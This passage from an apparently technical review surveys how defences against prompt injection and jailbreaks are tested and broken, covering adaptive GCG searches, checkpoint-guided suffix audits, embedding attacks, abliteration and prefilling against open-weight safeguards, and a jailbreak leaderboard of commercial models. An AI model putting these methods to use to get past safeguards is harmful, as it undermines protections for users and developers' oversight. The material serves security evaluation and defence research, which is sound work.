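Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had done similar work on a smaller scale. They tested eight defences against prompt injection on 100 cases, using agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their attacker had perfect knowledge and white-box access to both the agent and the defence. It could place an optimised string next to the malicious instruction, and each kind of defence determined how the attacker searched for that string:

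- Against defensive prompts and a fine-tuned model, ordinary GCG searched for a string that made the agent call the attacker's tool, with the defence in place during the search.
- Against two detectors, the search also rewarded strings that made the detector answer "harmless".
- Against a perplexity filter, a method called AutoDAN built readable text one token at a time.
- Against a paraphraser, the attacker used the two-step search that Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had demonstrated on a single example in 2023.

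Every attack succeeded more than half the time. One detector caught 61% of the plain injections. When the attacker added the fitted strings, the detector caught 1% of the injections aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

Comparing the plain injections with the fitted ones exaggerates the effect of fitting, because the plain ones contain no optimised string. On the Llama agent, plain injections worked only 9% of the time even without a defence, so much of the rise to above 50% may come from optimisation in general rather than fitting. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that GCG had optimised against the undefended agent, which is a fairer comparison.

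| Defence | Agent's model | ASR with a string optimised for no defence | ASR with a string fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attackers could compute gradients on the agent, and they differed mainly in whether the search was fitted to the defence. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on the perplexity filter uses a different algorithm and the attack on the paraphraser needs an extra search. Fitting still added between 26 and 52 points, more than knowledge of the defence added against MELON. One plausible reason is that the MELON search could use the defended system's responses even without the paper, whereas the unfitted strings here came from a search run without the defence.

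The results apply to small models using one defence at a time. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how the defences affected ordinary use. Their strings targeted only the agent's first action, so attacks that needed a second step benefited less. Kurakin and colleagues cite later research that found optimised strings less effective on larger and newer models.

### Independent repetitions

The designers of the twelve defences don't seem to have published a detailed reply to Nasr and colleagues, but related tests by other teams give some idea of how reliable the findings are.

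He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the twelve defences on prompt injection. They used six adaptive attacks, including a search with Nasr and colleagues' default settings, and recorded the highest ASR for each defence. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average ASR rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

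This supports the direction of the original finding but not its size. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, the defences that did best in the static tests. The true gap between static and adaptive attacks may be even smaller, since the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. The agents were also much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a small model may fail to complete an attacker's task simply because it is bad at using tools.

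*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an uninformed attacker, which doesn't know which defence is present, if any, and learns only how many times each injection succeeded. An LLM uses those counts to guess what kind of defence is active and writes the next injection accordingly. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the ten defences tested kept the static attack's ASR close to zero, but the adaptive attack had a higher ASR against four of those five. Against PIGuard, ASR rose from 0% to 28%. It reached 71% against PIGuard in Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attacker could see the guard's score, so a PIGuard figure means little without a description of the attacker and the model.

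*Learning to Inject* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, used the search from *The Attacker Moves Second* as a baseline, which reached success rates of 40% and 35% in the paper's two sets of results. The paper also found that MetaSecAlign stopped nearly all injections written from templates but remained vulnerable to an attacker LLM trained by reinforcement learning. Tramèr worked on both papers, so this isn't a fully independent check. *PISmith* (2026), by Yin, Geng and colleagues from a different group, trained an attacker LLM with only black-box access and found current prompt injection defences vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. The coding assistants in *Locks Tested Without Burglars* also raised attack success rates against Data Sentinel and MELON.

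Nobody outside the original team can easily repeat the exact attacks. Ma and colleagues object that people often helped to generate the attacks, which makes them hard to reproduce or scale up. Kurakin and colleagues report that most teams with adaptive attackers keep the code or models private for fear of misuse, and that they found only one attacker they could rerun. Researchers who want to test a new defence in the same way have to build their own version of the attacks, and a weak version will make the defence look stronger than it is.

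### Defences that have held up so far

Nasr and colleagues left out the defences most likely to withstand their attacks. CaMeL, IPIGuard and similar systems have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection then can't add a new action, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Leaving these systems out was reasonable for that benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues add that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But the twelve defences they tested, all of which failed, aren't a fair sample of all defences against prompt injection.

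Of the five defences tested in *AutoDojo*, only Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, kept the adaptive attack's success rate near zero. Ma and colleagues found that defences which restrict the agent's actions generally did best. These defences depend on the user's intent being clear, however, and attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said.

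Progent's result came from a test in which the attacker didn't know the defence was in place. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the missing test for Progent and CaMeL, in which the attacker knows the defence's policy and optimises against it. Such defences might withstand this attacker or fail as the earlier ones did, and according to the proposal "neither is known today".

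*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive LLM attacker to test nine configurations meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach probably won't work as well against jailbreaks, because a developer can write a filter that blocks a known password but can't list every way of explaining how to make a weapon.

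He and colleagues also trained a defence, RETA, which has the agent reason about whether each action follows from the user's task. None of their six adaptive attacks exceeded an ASR of 10% against it, and the average ASRs on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If each attack ran on the same 40 cases, those averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials. At least one attack could then have broken up to 17.5% of cases on one model and 22.5% on the other, if no two attacks succeeded on the same case. That would still be a good result, but He and colleagues were testing their own defence, and they used small models.

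Newer models are also harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues took 80 AgentDojo scenarios, as Nasr and colleagues had, and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's deployed defences on. They broke 6 of the 80 with 25 queries each, and the one public attacker they could rerun broke 2. The original search had broken all 80 on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, though with a much larger budget. Recent Gemini models also resist more than 99% of injections that people wrote in an earlier public competition, but this figure comes from replaying old attacks, so it has the weaknesses of any static test.

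More designers now test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for example, trains a separate prompt injection attacker for each model it tests, including the undefended one. This is the right comparison for judging whether a defence makes a model safer, because each model faces an attacker trained to exploit its particular weaknesses.

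Comparable evidence for jailbreak defences is scarce, and the fully informed attack on RTV, the replacement for JBShield, came from the defence's own designers.

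## Using weights and training checkpoints in a test

In most of the attacks in the last section, the attacker learned from a defended system's replies. A developer testing its own model also has the weights, and may have kept checkpoints from training, which outsiders rarely see. The developer can use these to look for weaknesses that a search limited to the chat window would miss.

### What access to the weights adds

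White-box access gives a tester more than gradients. The tester can also read the hidden states, as Derya and Sunar did to beat JBShield, and change things that a chat user can't, including the weights.

The access an attacker needs to find an attack can differ from the access anyone needs to use it.

| What the tester changes | What the search needs | Who could use the result |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's text, guided by gradients | The final weights | Anyone who can send text to the same model |
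| The prompt's text, guided by gradients at successive checkpoints | Weights from several points in training | Anyone who can send text to the same model |
| The numbers that represent each token inside the model | The final weights | Someone running their own copy |
| The weights | The final weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers | Someone running or renting the altered copy |

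A company that keeps its weights private still has reason to run the searches in the first two rows, because an outsider might come across the same text some other way. If a company publishes its weights, it has to consider every row.

A "white-box" attacker isn't always allowed to fine-tune the model. Xu and colleagues, for example, give their white-box attackers the parameters, gradients and architecture but rule out fine-tuning and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply for it). A defence that passes a test under those rules might still fail against someone who briefly fine-tunes the model.

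### Why a failed gradient attack is weak evidence

GCG can fail because its search gets stuck, even when a working suffix exists, as the Purple Problem experiments showed. It can also fail because of a bug, which is a particular risk in white-box tests because the evaluator has to connect the attack to the defence's internals, often with new code.

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection, seem to have had such a bug. SecAlign, StruQ's successor, trains the model on pairs of replies so that it prefers answering the user to obeying an injected instruction. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) report in *Alignment Under Pressure* that the original code searched for a suffix using one prompt template and then tested it in another. The published GCG success rates on Mistral-7B were 15% against StruQ and 1% against SecAlign. When Yang and colleagues retrained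 both defences and reran the attack on 50 samples, they got 88% and 18%. They think the mismatched templates probably caused the low published figures, although the retraining could account for part of the difference.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a worse case from image classification. A leading security conference had accepted a defence called SABRE, whose designers reported that the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. Correcting one line of their evaluation code raised the success rate to 100%. The published results already showed a sign of a problem, because they reported that the classifier was more accurate under attack than without one.

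An evaluator can catch many of these mistakes by running the attack on targets it should break. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a similar model with no defence, a defence that others have already broken, and a model built to be weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turns the last idea into a test for image classifiers. The test modifies the defended classifier so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then scores the attack by how often it finds them. One published attack scored only 0.04 because a flaw in the evaluation code changed the model's behaviour during the attack.

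Undefended models are the easiest control for a jailbreak or prompt injection test. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, standard GCG succeeded on 98% to 100% of samples against three undefended models, so their attack code worked. The search may still have been too weak for a defended model, which is harder to attack.

### The retest of Circuit Breakers

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In an embedding attack, the attacker adjusts these numbers directly, which no user could do, instead of choosing tokens. The numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient smoothly. This avoids GCG's main difficulty and makes the search easier.

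Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to interrupt themselves when they begin to produce harmful content. Their embedding attack succeeded 9.6% of the time against the Llama-3-8B version. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and raised its success rate to 100%.

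Chat users can't enter altered embeddings, so this didn't prove that Circuit Breakers would fail against a chat user. Schwinn and Geisler use embedding attacks as a sanity check on the evaluation. An attacker who can alter embeddings should almost always succeed, so a success rate of 9.6% suggests a problem with the attack.

The original evaluation also tested only attacks that tried to force the model to begin its response with a particular agreeable opening, according to the forum post *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Attacks using different openings worked moderately well, and an attack guided by the model's internal activations broke the defence easily.

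These results are now mainly of historical interest, because human red teamers and the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* later beat Circuit Breakers with ordinary text. An embedding attack is still worth running early because it takes little compute. If a well-built one fails, that is better evidence of robustness than a failed GCG run, because searching over embeddings is much easier. If it succeeds, the evaluator still has to find out whether any text has the same effect.

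### Following a model through its training

Yang and colleagues stayed with text and made the search easier by starting it from a better point. Their paper is now titled *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* and concentrates on prompt injection.

The audit applies to defences that fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small updates, θ₀ → θ₁ → … → θ_C, where θ₀ is the undefended model and θ_C is the finished, defended one. The audit relies on GCG breaking θ₀ easily, and on consecutive checkpoints being so similar that a suffix that breaks one should nearly break the next.

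1. Run GCG on the undefended model, starting from the usual row of exclamation marks.
2. Take the suffix it finds and use it as the starting suffix for a search on the next selected checkpoint.
3. Continue in this way until the search reaches the finished model. If the search fails at some checkpoint, carry the best suffix so far to the next one.

Each checkpoint gets at most 1,000 steps, and the search moves on if it makes no progress for 250. GCG itself is unchanged.

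A short calculation explains why small updates help the attacker. Write f(s; θ) for log P(y* | p, s), the quantity that GCG maximises, when the model has weights θ. If ℓ is the training loss and η the learning rate, one update changes f by roughly

−η ∇f · ∇ℓ,

with both gradients taken with respect to the weights. The defence trains the model to avoid replies like y*, so the two gradients tend to point the same way and f falls. But η is small, so f falls only a little, and a few token swaps may be enough to restore it. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition rather than proof. It assumes that the best suffix changes gradually as the weights do, and nothing guarantees that for discrete text. In the one search they plot in detail, the probability of success often dropped at a new checkpoint and then recovered within a few steps. Standard GCG, restarted from exclamation marks at each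 checkpoint, made progress on the early ones and then got almost nowhere.

An auditor needs only some of the training checkpoints. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with SecAlign produced 898, and Yang and colleagues used 20 samples to compare ways of choosing among them. Their preferred method keeps the checkpoints where the gradient of the training loss is largest, because the weights are changing most at those points.

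| Checkpoints used | How they were chosen | ASR | Average search steps per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 898 | All | 100% | 4,228 |
| 102 | Largest gradients | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | Largest gradients | 100% | 2,033 |
| 19 | Largest gradients | 50% | 1,721 |
| 19 | Evenly spaced | 65% | 4,676 |
| 5 | Largest gradients | 20% | 798 |

Choosing checkpoints by gradient saved a lot of computation, but with only 19 checkpoints it found fewer successful attacks than choosing them at even intervals. Most of the search steps used checkpoints from the 10th to the 50th update. A developer who wants to run this audit should therefore save many checkpoints, especially early in fine-tuning.

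Each step took about three seconds on an A100, a GPU common in research labs. At 2,033 steps, a sample takes about 1.7 hours, or 85 GPU-hours for 50 samples. The developer has to store the checkpoints but doesn't have to do extra training.

### What the audit found

The main experiment used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and 50 samples for each attack success rate. In each sample, a user gives the model a task and some data, and the data ends with an injected instruction to print "Hacked". The attacker can add a 20-token suffix. An attack succeeds if the reply begins with "Hacked".

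| Defence | Model | Standard GCG, 500 steps | Standard GCG, same budget as the audit | Search through checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The equal-budget column helps show whether the audit succeeded only because it ran for longer. A search through 100 checkpoints usually takes far more steps than a 500-step GCG run, so Yang and colleagues gave standard GCG as many steps on each sample as the audit had used. Against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, the longer run raised the success rate from 6% to 12%, while following the checkpoints raised it to 88%, so nearly all of the gain came from the starting suffixes. Against StruQ on the same model, extra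 steps alone raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 50%, so a longer ordinary test would have revealed a good part of the weakness. StruQ on Mistral-7B already failed badly against attacks that used no checkpoints.

The comparison could be stronger if it restarted GCG many more times from random suffixes, because extra steps from the same position don't help much once the search is stuck. Yang and colleagues tested random restarts, which succeeded on 6% of samples, but with only 500 steps in total. Since the search restarts only after 250 steps without progress, that allowed two starts at most. A test with thousands of steps and many restarts would better show how much an attacker could achieve through luck.

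Other improvements to GCG had much lower success rates than the audit's 88%. Starting from a suffix that had already worked on another sample gave 16%. Swapping several tokens at once, the best of three changes to the algorithm, also gave 16%, even with the audit's budget. The benefit of following the checkpoints isn't specific to GCG. On 20 samples, BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, had a 0% success rate against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B when run directly and 80% when it followed the checkpoints.

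Some of the suffixes also worked on prompts they weren't made for. Yang and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work on 10 samples at once, then tried it on 198 others. Against SecAlign, the suffix worked on 75% of these for Llama, 90% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen, while standard GCG with the same budget never exceeded 4%. On 500 samples from a different dataset, the Llama suffix fell to 40%, but the other two worked about as well as before. An attacker who obtained one of these suffixes could reuse it without doing any search.

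The developer can also train the model on successful attacks from the audit. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the defended Llama model again on 30 samples containing successful suffixes, then repeated the audit on 20 other samples. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Using suffixes from standard GCG instead lowered it only to 85%, which suggests that the model learned more from attacks that worked. However, all the samples used the same injected instruction, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other injections.

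### The evidence on jailbreaks

The paper has much less evidence on jailbreaks. Its first version included an experiment on Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of refusals. With a suffix of only three tokens, standard GCG succeeded on 20% of requests and the search through checkpoints on 60%. The test used 10 requests, so what the paper described as tripling the ASR was an increase from two successes to six.

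The current version reports a smaller gain in an appendix. With five-token suffixes, standard GCG had a success rate of 56% and the search through checkpoints 68%. The judge in both versions counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, but a model can easily give a useless answer without using one. The current version adds a judge that scores how fully a reply answers the harmful request, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

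Both versions compare the audit only with a 500-step GCG run. Unlike the prompt injection experiments, they include no baseline with equal computation, so the extra computation may explain some or all of the gain. The results show only that the method can be applied to jailbreak defences. Whether it would expose a weakness in a strong defence is untested.

### Whether a real attacker could do this

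A developer could object that an 88% attack success rate applies only to an attacker who doesn't exist, because no outsider has the checkpoints.

The suffix that the audit produces is ordinary text, so it counts towards V(T) even for an attacker with only a chat window. But V(T) doesn't measure how hard an attack is to find, and a suffix that nobody outside the company could find may matter little in practice. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested attackers with less access.

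An attacker who has the undefended and defended weights, but nothing in between, can make artificial checkpoints by mixing the two:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ₀ + λ θ_C,

with λ rising from 0 to 1. This is realistic for open models, because a defence often starts from a model that anyone can download. Searching through these mixtures succeeded on 90% of 20 samples, or 18. The actual training path seems to matter less than having a series of gradually harder models.

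Without the target's weights, an attacker has to search for a suffix on a surrogate, which is another model they control, and hope that it transfers to the target. Success depended on how closely the two models were related. Black-box transfer to a related defended model succeeded 63.9% of the time, while suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen surrogates never succeeded. A company whose defended model descends from a public one should therefore take the audit's results seriously, even if it keeps its own weights private. If its model has no close public relative, these experiments provide little evidence that transfer is a threat.

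The audit's first version predicted that StruQ and SecAlign would fail against better attacks, and later work supports this. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a relative of SecAlign, using an attacker LLM and no checkpoints. A developer who had run the audit before release would have known that such attacks existed. Checkpoints are also a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because they are hard to replace once leaked.

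The audit has other limits:

- Printing "Hacked" is an easy thing to ask of a model. A real injection might need an agent to find a document, attach it to an email and choose the recipient, and a suffix that secures the first word of a reply may not achieve all that.
- The models are small and old by current standards, and Yang and colleagues trained the defended versions themselves with slightly different hardware settings from the designers'.
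- No filter stood in front of the model. The paper recommends adding detectors that look for adversarial suffixes, and the audit doesn't measure how many of its suffixes they would catch.
- The method needs a fine-tuned defence. A guard model has its own training checkpoints that a developer could try using in the same way, but a defensive prompt has none.

### Attackers who can retrain the model

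Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. A few steps of training on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. In response, researchers have proposed durable safeguards, which are meant to survive such training. To test them, an evaluator looks for a training run that makes the model harmful again, rather than a jailbreak prompt.

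*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two of these defences. One of them, RepNoise, trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful content look like random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues used the designers' released model, code, data, settings and judge. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran the attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the learning rates the designers had tested, the most successful of the five runs made the model about as harmful as the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. With shuffling off, they reproduced the published result, so the designers had reported it correctly. That result came from one ordering of the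 data, and an attacker can try as many orderings as they like.

The other defence, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training it repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

the average over simulated attacks a of L(a(θ)),

where a(θ) is the model after the attack and L measures how harmful that model is. The main version aims to remove knowledge useful for making weapons, and the test is whether the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such topics stays near the level of guessing. This measures recovered knowledge, which isn't the same as a jailbreak success rate. The designers tested 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and called TAR the first method to withstand the rigorous red teaming they had set up.

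Different random seeds were enough to make TAR fail as well. Qi and colleagues also found that results for these defences could change greatly with:

- a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure
- small changes to the fine-tuning settings, such as how the learning rate rises and falls
- a small change to the prompt template used in the final evaluation

The template finding is a particular problem for claims that a model has forgotten something, because if rewording the question brings the answer back, the model still had the knowledge. Qi and colleagues report that methods said to remove information often leave it easy to recover.

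They kept their attacks mostly within the limits that the designers had set, so the safeguards failed against largely the kind of attacker they were meant to resist. They suggest making narrower claims, similar to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a safeguard survives a given number of fine-tuning steps, over a stated range of settings and with several random seeds. Such a claim would be useful even if someone with more time could break the safeguard.

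### Removing refusals without retraining

An attacker may have an easier option than the fine-tuning that durability tests usually assume. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two jailbreak methods that need no training. Abliteration compares the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then edits the weights to remove it. Prefilling starts the model's reply with an agreeable opening, which the model then continues.

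They applied both to TAR and to SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table gives ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests, without an attack and after abliteration.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
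| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered little protection once abliteration had removed the refusal direction. This makes sense, because SEAM prepares the model for a particular kind of training, and abliteration involves no training. A generic prefilled opening had a much smaller effect, adding at most nine percentage points to the rates for these models.

Abliteration's figures come from a rule that favours the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of the model and counted an attack as successful if any version complied with the request. One version picked at random had an attack success rate of only 4% against SEAM on BeaverTails. But an attacker with the weights can try versions on practice requests first, and ten versions chosen this way reached 70%.

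TAR's results are harder to trust. The table above shows 33% on HarmBench after abliteration, but another table in the same paper gives 77% for what should be the same search. Even before any attack, the TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, four times as many as the model with ordinary refusal training. Kuo and colleagues had trained their own copies of TAR to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues note that TAR's designers reported only marginal success when using it this way. We therefore can't learn much about TAR's main version from this experiment, and TAR's advantage over SEAM may be smaller than it looks.

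TAR and RepNoise were proposed only as defences against fine-tuning, but an attacker has no reason to use only fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the safety training. This lowered the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20%, which would still leave many of the attacks working.

*TamperBench* (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models and found that current defences built in during safety training mostly failed. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on examples that include a jailbreak. Results from one model family may not hold for another. Further training after the base model was associated with more resistance to tampering in one of Llama-3 and Qwen3, and less in the other.

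Some attacks on open-weight models don't need the weights either. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official API, so their test was black-box even though the weights are public. A prefilled reply written to look like a completed safety check succeeded 99.6% of the time and took about two and a half hours to develop. The generic opening was far less successful on Llama, although the two tests used different models as well as different prefills. The developer can block such an attack on its own service, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

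For an open-weight release, an evaluator should also measure what the model can do without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for comparing a model's dangerous capabilities before and after its safeguards are removed. When it came out in July 2025, public disclosures did not show that the leading developers of open-weight models were running such tests comprehensively.

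## Testing safeguards on deployed models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but customers of a hosted model can reach it only through the company's service. The company can add filters and monitors that users can't remove and often can't see. Testing the full service gives better evidence of what the public can get from it than testing the model alone, but these tests are harder to run and interpret.

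### How a live product differs from a bare model

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, described the usual layers of safeguards on a deployed model in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The developer trains the model to refuse. Separate monitors check the user's input, the model's private reasoning and its reply, while probes measure its internal states. A slower system reviews accounts afterwards. Someone who gets a refusal usually can't tell which layer produced it, so they don't know whether a small change would have worked or the whole approach is hopeless.

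The product may send requests to different models. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 about fermenting sake, the service treated this as a biology question and passed it down to a Claude Opus model. Testers have to record which model answered, or they will attribute one model's replies to another.

A model's settings can also affect its attack success rate (ASR). Help Net Security reports that in Cisco's tests of closed models, Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn ASR of 88% with reasoning switched off and roughly half that with it on. An ASR for this model is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states whether reasoning was on.

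Companies also ban accounts that send harmful requests. A ban can end a test early, so a low ASR may only reflect how few attempts the tester made. Real attackers face bans too, but Gleave considers bans weak for now because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He would rather require a minimum deposit, which would make every replacement account cost something without requiring customers to prove who they are.

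Finally, the product can change during the test. A developer who sees the attacks in its logs can train a filter on them, so an attack that works on Monday may fail by Thursday. The week's ASR then combines results from different versions of the product. To account for this, a tester can rerun every successful attack on the last day and report both results.

### What a developer can give testers

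The developer can remove most of these obstacles for people it trusts.

| Form of access | What it lets the tester do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Look for assumptions that an attack could violate | The tester spends the time working out what the layers are |
| Verdicts or scores from each layer | See which layer stopped an attack and how close the attack came | Every failure looks like the same refusal |
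| Versions with layers removed | Attack each component alone and measure what each layer adds | One strict layer hides weaknesses in the others |
| Exemption from bans | Pursue one line of attack long enough to refine it | The test ends when the account does |
| A frozen version | Repeat a successful attack and count how often it works | A patch turns a success into a failure halfway through |
| Time | Build an attack for this particular product | The tester falls back on attacks that already exist |

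Design documents give the attacker knowledge, layer scores give feedback, and time and exemption from bans increase the attack budget. A developer who says "We gave outside experts access" could mean any one of these, and so should list what the experts received.

If the developer objects that no outsider has the help the tester had, the tester can run the finished attack from an ordinary account on the public product.

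A public product shouldn't reveal scores from individual layers because they are too useful to attackers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered jailbreak defence from open models, with one guard on the input and another on the output. A strong standard attack had an ASR of 0% on unambiguously dangerous requests. An attack designed for layered systems reached 71% when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt, and a version prepared elsewhere, without feedback from the target, reached 33%.

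The two attackers differed in more than whether they knew which layer acted, so the difference between 33% and 71% doesn't measure the value of that knowledge alone. The difference is still a good reason for developers to return the same refusal from every layer and keep the details for their logs and testers.

Access usually comes with conditions. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in Anthropic's case covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The companies judge severity using rubrics the researchers can't see. Anthropic also has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone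 can submit a jailbreak and publish it once the timing is agreed.

Both writers have a stake in this. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, and Barton-Cooper says that xAI sent only an automated response when he reported a jailbreak in 2025. But if the terms they describe prevent testers with the best access from publishing their successes, the lack of a published jailbreak is weak evidence that a product is robust.

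### FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026

An outsider with none of this access can still compare products by running the same attacks against each. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, using only jailbreaks against flagship models from four companies.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. Some frame a request in a particular way, others disguise its text, and a few involve asking for more detail after the first answer. The team rewrote most of them because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective techniques resembled social engineering more than anything technical. Few of the 67 work alone, but they can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

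The team drew 1,000 combinations from these at random. An experienced red teamer then built 500 more, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice. Every combination was static, including the follow-up messages, and the attacker was in effect uninformed. The results therefore have the limits of any fixed attack set.

The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half made a harmful purpose clear. An automated judge counted a reply as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details listed in that request's rubric.

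Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages:

1. Try each combination on 8 requests per domain and keep it for any domain where at least 4 succeed.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Run what remains on all 72 requests, and call it a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeds on at least 75%.

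The screening probably rejected few universal jailbreaks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, assuming each attempt is independent.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 |
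| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals include any combination that is universal in at least one domain. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no such combinations.

The same attacks worked on Grok and Gemini, so the zero success rates can't be due to outdated attacks, as they might be in a test of one product. The difference between the companies is real and very large.

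### Reading the counts and the zeros

The totals of 448 and 249 depend heavily on the attacks chosen. The red teamer kept reusing the same effective techniques, so many of the successes are variations on a few ideas. With 1,000 expert combinations instead of 500, the totals would presumably have been much higher for the same two products.

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. They mostly worked in domains where random search had worked. Knowing which techniques tend to succeed therefore made a big difference, even though the expert didn't adapt the attacks to any model.

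The random search found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 combinations, but this result is easy to misread. If more than about 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations were universal in some domain, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including one. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the random search alone can't rule out hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks built from these 67 techniques. The expert's 500 failures make that many unlikely, but we can't say how unlikely, because they weren't a random sample.

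The judge's errors also make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 600 replies and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If it missed jailbreaks at that rate throughout, an attack that worked every time would score about 76% and only just count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, the same attack would score 67% and would not qualify.

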